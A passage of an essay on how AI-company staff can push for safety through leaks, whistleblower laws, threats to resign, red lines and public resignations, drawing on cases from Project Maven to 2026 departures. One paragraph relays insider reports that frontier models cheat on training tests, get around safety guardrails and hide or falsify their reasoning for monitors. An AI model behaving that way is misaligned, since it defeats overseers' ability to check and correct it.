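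A current employee who speaks alone, under their own name, has less protection than someone on a list of 1,171 people. The risk seems to vary by company. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon's warning and kept his job at Anthropic. A capabilities researcher there, who thinks the world is developing AI incredibly recklessly, reported regularly voicing such views inside the company with little social penalty, but did not expect the same at other companies.

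A safety researcher at Google DeepMind described a subtler limit in 2025. Large companies let employees talk to journalists and podcasters only if they trust them to avoid remarks that would make a damaging headline, and communications staff often have the right to edit the recording. An employee who made such remarks would probably lose permission to give interviews before losing the job. The researcher thought this was normal for a large company and complied. As a result, the public hears mostly the views that safety staff can share without embarrassing their employer, and may conclude that the staff have matters under control.

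Anonymous disclosure to a journalist avoids that filter. The sources behind Mills's report of 24 November 2026 gave technical reasons for doubting that OpenAI and Anthropic could safely release their strongest internal models. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, also makes capable models better at cheating on those tests, including by getting around safety guardrails. Researchers used to watch for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the sources said the strongest models now sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. Insiders disagree about whether these problems can be fixed.

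Several employees also told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become, and that they feared the executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Because both companies replied on the record, outsiders have something to check later. Anonymity protects the employees but weakens their criticism, because readers cannot judge their seniority or motives and the companies can answer in general terms.

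### The October 2026 dismissals

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang managed safety programmes and, according to the three, coined the term "pacing" that the July petition adopted.

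OpenAI says the fired researchers mishandled sensitive information. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company says it found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it says the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The company has not officially given this as the reason for the firings.

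The three replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story about the monitoring of OpenAI's newest models to the technology site *The Information*, and pointed out that the article had harmed their own work. Each also had a separate explanation:

- Korbak said he was told, with nothing in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
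- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and had kept his managers informed.
- Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

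Outsiders cannot tell from the published evidence which account is right. METR and Redwood jointly investigated the breach with OpenAI's permission, so employees were expected to talk to their staff, but disappearing messages would leave the company with no record of what its employees had shared. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke rules that OpenAI had rarely enforced. The three wrote that OpenAI was still drawing up its policies for the investigation while it was under way. If so, their colleagues have good reason to be nervous whichever side is right, because they cannot tell which ordinary contact with outsiders will later count as a violation.

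The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and in November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to place assessors inside the company, so the feared use of the dismissals to cut off METR did not happen. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October asking him to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

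### Telling a regulator

Two sets of rules apply to an employee who wants to report a danger to the authorities, and a third has been proposed. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither the bill nor the amendment was law at the beginning of December 2026.

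| | SB 53 (California) | EU rules | Grassley's bill (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Employees; the defence-bill version adds contractors |
| What they may report | Danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | A "substantial and specific" danger to the public, or a breach of law |
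| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues able to fix the problem | The company, public authorities and, in some cases, the public | Authorities and people inside the company |

SB 53 also forbids contracts that would stop these employees from making such reports, and it requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel and keep the person who used it informed. Its main weakness is the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which must be one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Someone worried about poor monitoring would have to argue that it could lead to harm on that scale, which the Hugging Face breach did not cause. A capability researcher who notices a danger outside their own job may have no protection under SB 53. The law also doesn't cover talking to a journalist or to METR, so it would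 not by itself have protected Korbak's conversations even if they were the real reason for his dismissal.

The European rules cover more people and also protect those who go public when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. They are limited to breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting those risks can itself be a breach. The European rules probably do little for an employee dismissed in San Francisco.

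Grassley's bill comes closest to what the signatories of "Right to Warn" wanted, because an employee would not have to identify a broken law to be protected. American courts have applied the "substantial and specific" test to federal government workers for decades without requiring a catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues also praise the bill for requiring only a reasonable belief from workers and for barring clauses that force disputes into private arbitration. But a legal remedy comes after the dismissal, perhaps years later, and cannot restore the access that made the person useful inside the company. The number of reports staff have made to regulators is not public, so it is too early to say whether these protections work.

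### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House until 1966, tried to explain in *The Atlantic* in 1968 why so many officials who doubted the Vietnam War had kept quiet. One of his answers was the "effectiveness trap", in which an official at a meeting with powerful people gives way on today's question to remain "effective" on a later one. Thomson wrote that junior staff did this to build a career, and that even senior men with wealth and secure reputations did it because they feared losing their connection with power. The same reasoning made resignation rare, since an official who stayed could always hope to prevent a few bad things.

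Waiting is sometimes the right choice, which is why sensible people fall into the trap. Suppose, on the scale of the earlier examples, that objecting now has a 5% chance of changing a decision worth 200 points, for an expected gain of 10. Objecting to a later decision worth 1,000 points would also have a 5% chance of success, for an expected gain of 50. Speaking now brings a 30% risk of losing the access needed later. If the person is certain to speak later, that risk is an expected loss of 15 points, so waiting is better by 5. If there is only an even chance that they will speak later, waiting is worth 25 points and speaking now is worth 27.5. Waiting is better only if that chance is above two-thirds, and a person who has already held back three times should not put it that high. AI makes the trap worse because each model is more powerful than the last, so there is always a more important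 decision ahead for which to save one's influence.

Officials who did speak up could fail in another way. Under Secretary of State George Ball argued against escalation early on, and Thomson describes how his colleagues made him the official devil's advocate. They invited him to state his objections, he felt he had done his duty, they felt they had heard the opposing case, and the war continued. President Johnson would greet another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The United States had about 23,000 troops in Vietnam at the end of 1964 and more than 300,000 when Ball left in September 1966. Thomson allowed that things might have got worse faster without Ball.

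An AI company can treat its safety staff in the same way without meaning to. Its leaders may fund their research, publish it, and agree with their warnings in public while the training schedule stays the same. A researcher there can easily mistake this agreement for influence. OpenAI's pause in September is a counterexample, because the company gave up training time. The researcher should therefore look for decisions in which the company gave up something valuable, and ask whether it would have made them without the objection.

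Pay and status also affect how people judge their own influence. Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in November 2026 that incentives pull safety-minded people towards the companies. Frontier companies offer them high salaries, shares that may become very valuable, the strongest models to study, and colleagues they admire. The companies also offer a flattering reason to accept, which is that the world needs careful people on the inside. Honest guesses about v run from zero to 20%, so a person who wants to stay can pick a number that justifies staying without lying. People who stop believing in inside influence also tend to leave, so those who remain mostly agree that it works.

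### The case for working inside

Current staff have answers to this. The Google DeepMind researcher who accepted limits on media appearances also declined to call publicly for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The researcher thought that a ban was politically out of reach and that governments would probably implement one badly. A public call from one more employee would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and weaken the researcher's influence over the company's safety decisions. In the researcher's experience, employees could have such influence, though it depended heavily on the person, the post and the company. The researcher thought people who want to change opinion inside a company would do better to write a memo and share frightening examples of current AI behaviour in popular internal channels. The researcher also argued that public silence is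 weak evidence of corruption, because many safety staff do not think a ban is the best policy.

That last reply is fair, and it weakens arguments from incentives generally. High pay may explain why someone holds a belief without making the belief false. Campaigners outside the companies have incentives too, since donors and journalists reward alarm.

The researcher's critics focused more on policymakers. They argued that when a company's safety staff warn of risks but never say they would rather everyone stopped, officials conclude that the staff cannot be very worried. They thought a dozen respected people at one company could shift opinion inside it, and later outside, by saying they wanted everyone to stop. The researcher doubted that even fifty employees across the companies would publicly call for a halt. More than a thousand later signed the July petition *Pacing the Frontier*, but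 its text is much milder than a call for a halt, so it does not refute this doubt. It does show that worried staff had underused the easiest way to speak publicly.

The Anthropic capability researcher stayed for a different reason, thinking that the work was good on balance because it gave Anthropic in particular more influence, even after counting acceleration as a harm. The researcher added that quitting would probably be right if large numbers of people at rival companies felt the same way. Many of the people who stay may be waiting for one another in this way, and arguing inside their own company cannot resolve this because the people they are waiting for work elsewhere.

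## Threatening to leave

Hirschman thought that managers listen more to a member who might leave, but they can still refuse the member's demands. Let p be the probability managers assign to the person leaving, L the loss if that happens, and G what the managers would give up by agreeing. They have reason to agree when p·L is greater than G. Suppose a researcher's departure would cost a company $20 million and the managers see a one-in-ten chance of it. The expected loss is then $2 million, which might persuade them to run some extra safety tests but won't make them give up a $200 million contract.

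A company loses little when someone who is easy to replace leaves. An offer of another job makes a threat to leave more believable, because managers know that few people quit without one. The company's loss grows more than in proportion to the number of colleagues who join in, since it can fill one post quickly but not 150. The threat also works only if managers can grant the demand. One company can cancel a contract or delay a release, but it cannot end the AI race.

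Top AI researchers are well placed to threaten to leave. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that pay packages for the most sought-after reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised, and the company came to support an auditing bill in California. Staff say they helped cause OpenAI's shift towards regulation, while a spokesperson attributed it to what the company was seeing in its own technology. Curi describes no open threat to resign, and the researchers may not have needed one. But OpenAI dismissed three employees the day before the article appeared, so scarce skills may not protect everyone who dissents.

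The number of people a threat needs is less clear. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a campaign to stop Google signing a military contract. Alex Turner, then a research scientist there, judged that Google would accept losing 100 ordinary engineers but not a few people it could hardly replace. He also thought large groups were easy to break up. Managers could offer senior members a $15 million retention bonus each, and once a few accepted, the rest would not know who was still committed. If a threat needs five people and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing the bonus, all five hold firm only 33% of the time, whereas one indispensable person holds firm 80% of the time. But if losing any one of the five would be enough to sway the company, the group is the stronger threat, because at least one of them will almost certainly hold firm.

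### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to interpret drone footage with AI, work that could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping. By early April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). They asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". They also warned that the work would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*.

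Google's managers at first refused. Signatures rose to about 4,000, and in May about a dozen employees resigned in protest, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. Google then decided not to renew the contract. The dozen were only about 0.3% of the signers, but their resignations showed that some people objected strongly enough to give up their jobs, and managers could not tell how many would follow. The demand was also fairly easy to grant, because Google only had to let one contract expire.

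Google then published AI principles that promised not to build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. According to Turner, the principles led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract that year. The promise was narrower than the ban on "warfare technology" that the signers had wanted. It also gave them no power to enforce it, so Google would keep it only as long as its managers thought breaking it would be worse for the company.

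### What became of the weapons pledge

Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025, as the privacy group EPIC recorded in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). It promised instead "appropriate human oversight" and attention to widely accepted principles of international law. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reports that Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change by writing that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018.

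In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The two sides agreed that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. But Google cannot veto the government's lawful decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. About 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, rising to about 1,000 by early May, but Google went ahead.

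*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) examines why the staff had lost so much leverage. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven and shares the reporter's surname, said layoffs had weakened tech workers. She added that after 2018 Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, so an objector had fewer places to go and Google could point to its rivals. Refusing had also become more expensive. When Anthropic rejected the terms, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. In other words, p and L had fallen and G had risen.

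The 2018 protest still had some effect on the Pentagon. Turner cites a *New York Times* report that some of its officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and might back out again.

Turner had put most of his hope in Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal without limits. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google signed the contract and Dean stayed. Turner infers from the lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave, but this is only a guess, because even an indispensable person's threat can fail. Turner resigned, and he knew of only one other person who left over the deal.

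### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's staff made a much stronger threat. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company removed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their work as a board. It added that the independent directors held no shares and that the board's duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone.

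Microsoft set up a new subsidiary for Altman and Brockman to run. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the subsidiary. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman and now regretted it. The new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, also threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Altman returned five days after his removal.

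Much of this threat was a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays a *Business Insider* report that current and former staff had not wanted to work at Microsoft, which they saw as bureaucratic. They also stood to lose money, because investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that the sale would almost certainly fall through without Altman.

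The directors could not safely assume the staff were bluffing, because 97% of them had signed and even a small chance that they meant it put the whole company at risk. According to the signers, the board had replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But at Microsoft the staff could have gone on building the same kind of models where the board had no say, so even a director who cared only about oversight had a great deal to lose.

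Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about the signers' motives in *Why did OpenAI employees sign*. Some pointed to the share sale, and others to loyalty or fear of being one of the few who hadn't signed if Altman returned. One, who worked in finance, said they would have considered leaving any employer that fired its chief executive without explanation. Another concluded that nearly all the staff opposed OpenAI's charter, but the letter is poor evidence for that, because the directors had given few details of what Altman had done and signing committed nobody to leave.

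So the strongest threat on record in AI succeeded against a board that said it was acting on its duty of oversight. The directors had named no particular danger from a model, and Altman testified in May 2026 that he had not tried to deceive them. At the same trial, former director Tasha McCauley described growing doubts that the board had meaningful oversight of the for-profit company as the stakes for AI safety rose (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Whoever was right, the staff overruled the directors, whose job was to restrain the company.

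A mass threat to leave can serve whatever most of the staff want, and staff who own shares have a reason to want growth. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that employees angry about a pause in AI development could break it from inside or take their skills to a rival, which gives managers a strong reason never to begin one. It suggests that companies plan how to keep their capability researchers happy during a pause. Opinion may have shifted since 2023, as the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest, but that statement involved no threat to leave.

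### Red lines set in advance

A red line is an event that a person names beforehand as a reason to leave. It helps most when an organisation changes gradually, because people tend to compare each step with the one before it. A Google researcher who had resolved in 2018 to leave if the company dropped its weapons pledge would have known to leave in February 2025. Without that resolution, the researcher could have treated the change as a matter of wording, and the 2026 contract as already allowed by the new wording. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement of the change, later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". A red line also helps against the effectiveness trap, because the person makes the decision before having any influence to protect.

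A vague red line is much less effective than a specific one. In 2018 Hassabis, Dean and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that staying at Google is inconsistent with this pledge. A signatory could answer that the contract covers many uses and that Google has not agreed to build a weapon. The pledge did not specify what event would require signatories to act or what they would do, so the dispute has no clear answer. Turner thinks signatories should explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it, or quit. He warns that otherwise their next promise will be less credible.

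The event also has to be one that the person would notice. Google cannot see how the military uses Gemini on a classified network, so a researcher who vowed to leave if the model helped to choose targets might never learn that it had. A vow to leave if Google signed a contract without a binding ban on that use would have worked. Someone worried about catastrophe might vow to leave if the company released a model that scored above a danger threshold in the company's own tests, without the safeguards required by the version of its policy in force on a stated date. The date matters because the company can rewrite the policy. The researcher should also say how soon after the event they would leave.

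Unvested equity, meaning shares that employees receive only if they stay, makes such promises harder to keep and easier for managers to doubt. A researcher with $3 million due over three years could wait for it, but if the company grants another $1 million every year, the researcher always has about as much to lose by leaving. In *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a commenter struggled to imagine a large share of AI staff giving up such sums. Some individuals do, including Jacob Coxon, who forfeited equity on leaving Anthropic. Shares can also strengthen a threat, as at OpenAI, where employees were defending the value of theirs. But employees who threaten to leave over safety usually want the company to give up revenue, so their equity weakens the threat.

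A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* suggests that people who join an AI company live well below their salary and keep enough friends outside it that leaving would not cut them off. Besides red lines, the commenter proposes "yellow lines" that would oblige a person to seriously reconsider staying. Anyone who is still not prepared to lose the money should not announce a red line. The bluff by OpenAI's staff succeeded because 747 people made it together. When one researcher bluffs, managers can refuse and wait. If the researcher stays, managers will take the next threat less seriously, perhaps even when it comes from someone else.

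Someone who carries out a threat to resign has nothing more to withhold. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* proposes a way around this. Researchers would promise to stop capability work for at least K months, but only once at least N employees at each frontier company, in every country, had signed the same promise. Those who stopped could do safety work or take leave instead of resigning. The weakness is that the promise would bind nobody if even one company had too few signers.

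### What an announced line costs

Announcing a red line can damage trust. Managers may see the person as a future opponent, stop inviting them to meetings where decisions are made, or withhold information that would show the company had crossed the line. Hassabis makes a broader case against red lines in remarks that Turner quotes. After failing to negotiate a more independent structure for DeepMind within Google, he decided that people who set red lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. He chose to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be included in the discussion when a safety question came up.

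Hassabis is right that nobody can foresee every case, which is a good reason to review a red line on fixed dates and record the reasons for any change. Turner replies that a person involved in the decisions faces the same pressures as any written rule, and also has shares and friendships at stake. He adds that Hassabis's involvement produced no binding limits in the Pentagon contract. That is strong evidence about one contract, though Hassabis may have prevented something worse that outsiders never saw.

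In *When would you leave Anthropic*, Lovkush describes a conversation in which a capability researcher at Anthropic raised a different doubt. The researcher expected public red lines to become a formality, with staff copying a weak, standard statement. Lovkush suggested that staff instead announce every six months that they had weighed the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave. This would be harder to do thoughtlessly, but it is a weaker threat because it doesn't tell the company in advance what would make someone leave.

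Losing trust matters more for people with more influence. In the earlier examples, staying was worth 12 points for a researcher with a 2% yearly chance of changing a decision. If the loss of trust from announcing a line halves that chance, the researcher loses 6 points. If the line concerns a decision worth 1,000 points, announcing it is worthwhile as long as it makes the bad decision at least 0.6 percentage points less likely. A senior person with a 20% yearly chance would lose 60 points and need a drop of 6 percentage points, though a threat from someone that senior should also have more effect.

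A researcher who cannot risk losing access can still write down what event would make them leave and give the note to a friend outside the company. This puts no pressure on managers, but the friend can ask the researcher awkward questions if that event happens. Colleagues who show each other these notes also learn who would leave with them.

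## Resigning in public

When a company crosses a researcher's red line, the researcher can leave quietly or say why in public. The earlier example used a made-up 1% chance that a public exit would change something outside the company. Past protest resignations, first from governments and lately from AI companies, give a rough idea of the real chance and of what people lose by resigning this way.

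### What happened to officials who protested

Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck's *Resignation in Protest* (1975) is the classic count of protest resignations among senior American officials in the twentieth century. It classes a resignation as a protest if the official openly criticised the government at any time from six months before leaving to two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, gives its main results for both the American officials and the British ministers used as a comparison.

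| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resigners who protested | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who did so | 20% | 41.7% |

The American percentages are consistent with a sample of 389 people, of whom 34 protested. One of those 34 regained equal rank, but about seven would have at the quiet resigners' rate. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries. The British percentages are consistent with 42 protesters and 36 quiet resigners, so the protesters' small advantage there amounts to one or two people.

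Weisband and Franck attributed the difference to the platform a resigner keeps. A British minister who resigns is still a member of Parliament and can go on arguing there, while an American appointee usually goes home. Martin Herz, reviewing the book in the Foreign Service Journal (1975), called this the "what ever happened to Walter Hickel?" argument. Hickel had served in President Nixon's cabinet and then faded from view.

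Shapiro doubted that the numbers could show how protest affects a career. A protester might stay out of government because the other party won the next election, or because they no longer wanted a post. Quiet resigners might also be more open-minded people whom any president would rather appoint. These are fair objections to the size of the gap between the two groups, but protest would still be a career risk unless they explained nearly all of it. Davis (2017), in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, accepted the finding and gave good advice for officials whose main concern is working in Washington again, which was to dissent inside and, if they had to go, to leave quietly with a bland excuse.

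The best-known American resignations in protest did have an effect. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. Richardson resigned, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Shapiro credits the two with forcing Nixon to give up the White House tapes and with starting the impeachment inquiry. They were very senior, they acted at once, and everyone could understand the order they had refused. The third in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order and stayed because he thought another resignation would cripple the department. He then kept the investigation running and appointed a new prosecutor, so the outcome may have depended on his decision to stay as well as on the resignations.

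Protest seems to have become more common in Washington since then. Clark's *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (2021) found more than a hundred principled resignations during Donald Trump's first term, using a broader definition than Weisband and Franck's. Most of these people sat part-time on advisory boards and had little to lose. Six members of a presidential council on HIV resigned together in June 2017, and Trump dismissed the rest six months later. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the watchdog group CREW, counts 72 people who left in the first months of the second term. One was the prosecutor Danielle Sassoon, who refused an order to drop corruption charges against the mayor of New York. At least six colleagues followed. A judge later dismissed the case permanently, although the government had wanted to be able to revive it. But no serving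 American general or admiral had resigned on principle in twenty years, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020).

### Eight resignations from AI companies

There seems to be no comparable count for AI companies, only a list of well-known cases. *After a decade of failed bills and three years of resignations* (Gioino, 2026) compares several of them by whether Congress responded.

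| Who and when | Post | Public charge | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Google; a pioneer of deep learning | AI in general is becoming dangerous | Much press, no bill |
| Ilya Sutskever, May 2024 | Chief scientist of OpenAI | None | No bill |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Joint head of OpenAI's Superalignment team | Safety had lost out to products | OpenAI dissolved the team; no bill |
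| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | OpenAI researcher | OpenAI was silencing people who left | OpenAI dropped the terms |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic safety researcher | "The world is in peril" | No bill |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | OpenAI research scientist | Advertising would lead OpenAI to break promises to users | No known change |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic researcher, previously at OpenAI | Both companies were racing recklessly to superintelligence | Several bills, no law |
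| David Robinson, October 2026 | OpenAI safety team | Constant launches left too little time for care | No known change |

Seniority mattered less than one would expect. Hinton and Sutskever were among the most eminent people in the field, while Coxon was 27 and had barely started at Anthropic. Sutskever could have had an enormous audience but made no public accusation. Similarly, several American diplomats in their thirties shocked Washington in the early 1990s by resigning publicly over their government's inaction in Bosnia, as The Intercept's *Should officials resign when the government goes crazy* (2017) describes.

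Kokotajlo's case had the clearest result. His complaint about the exit terms was specific, journalists could check it against a document, and OpenAI could fix the problem by sending letters. Hitzig's complaint was specific too. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* summarises her newspaper column, which compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's and argued that advertising would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. But OpenAI would have had to give up revenue to satisfy her. Managers can act on a specific complaint, but they are more likely to do so when it costs little.

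Only two of the eight are known to have put money at risk: Kokotajlo, who could have lost nearly $2 million, and Coxon. Coxon was also unusual in having colleagues still at the company who backed him by name. His timing was good too, since he resigned a few weeks after the AI companies had disclosed serious incidents. Robinson's timing was worse, because his essay for *The Atlantic*, which argued that AI companies need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, appeared at about the time OpenAI dismissed three safety staff. The newsletter *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put the dismissals at the top and Robinson's essay well below.

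Resigning in public seems to carry lighter penalties in AI than in Washington. AI companies compete for researchers, and Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI. In that respect an AI researcher is more like the British minister than the American appointee, at least while there are several employers and the researcher doesn't condemn them all.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon was a capability researcher who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff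 had not really taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Five days later the first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026), which put Leike's resignation at 6 million views and Sharma's at about 1 million.

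Coxon gave more detail in an interview the next day, which Axios' *Scoop* reported. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and its shares start to vest after six, so he lost all of them. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which he had just called irresponsible. Critics pointed out that Anthropic accounted for little of his three years, and some put his time there at only six weeks.

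Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but was afraid it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". So he was warning outsiders, rather than exposing wrongdoing, when he said that the people building AI believed it might kill everyone by the end of the decade, that executives said so more freely in private than to the press, and that the race would make them careless.

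His colleagues could check such a claim more easily than outsiders. Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher at Anthropic who publicly agreed with him, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said that he was speaking for himself, and that researchers have only methods that nudge AI systems towards better behaviour. The blogger lists Joe Benton as another serving colleague who agreed, but Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he had left two weeks earlier and was about to join the evaluator METR. Two safety staff at OpenAI also said the companies should slow down.

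These replies probably explain much of the difference between this case and Leike's and Sharma's. Both Gioino and paddo think so, and the explanation fits East Germany in 1989, when people learned how many others shared their doubts. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, which is good evidence that Coxon had described his colleagues' beliefs correctly but no evidence that the danger is that large.

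Sceptics suspected a stunt. *The Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within a quarter of an hour. That suggests he briefed people in advance, as anyone who wanted to be heard would. Others said that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with no ties to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander adds that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The advertising theory fits Coxon especially badly, since he had given up his shares in the company.

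### What followed in Washington

Politicians responded within days. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the thread "scary as hell". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay calling for slower progress, which other company leaders then endorsed. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

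Coxon and Amodei disagreed about what to do. Coxon had written that the problem might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wrote that his proposal "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His proposal was far milder than SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), under which a company would stop at once and tell the public why. In paddo's view, agreeing with Coxon required no sacrifice from Amodei and changed nothing. That seems too harsh, since Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but paddo is right about the central demand.

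By 9 October members of Congress had several AI proposals. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were backing a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had proposed the FRONTIER Act, which many Democrats rejected because it would override state AI laws. Two House Democrats were preparing a bill to create a federal standards agency and an emergency switch that would let the government shut models down. Senator Maria Cantwell had published a framework for constant oversight by officials and independent experts. Hashim and Irwin, who describe these proposals, expected none to pass in 2026.

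In the November midterm elections the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined two issues, and someone angry about a data centre's electricity use may not care about superintelligence. The Democrats' plans were still unclear on 1 December. Their incoming House speaker had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some future committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own committees' authority. The party will still need Republican votes to pass most bills, and Trump can veto them.

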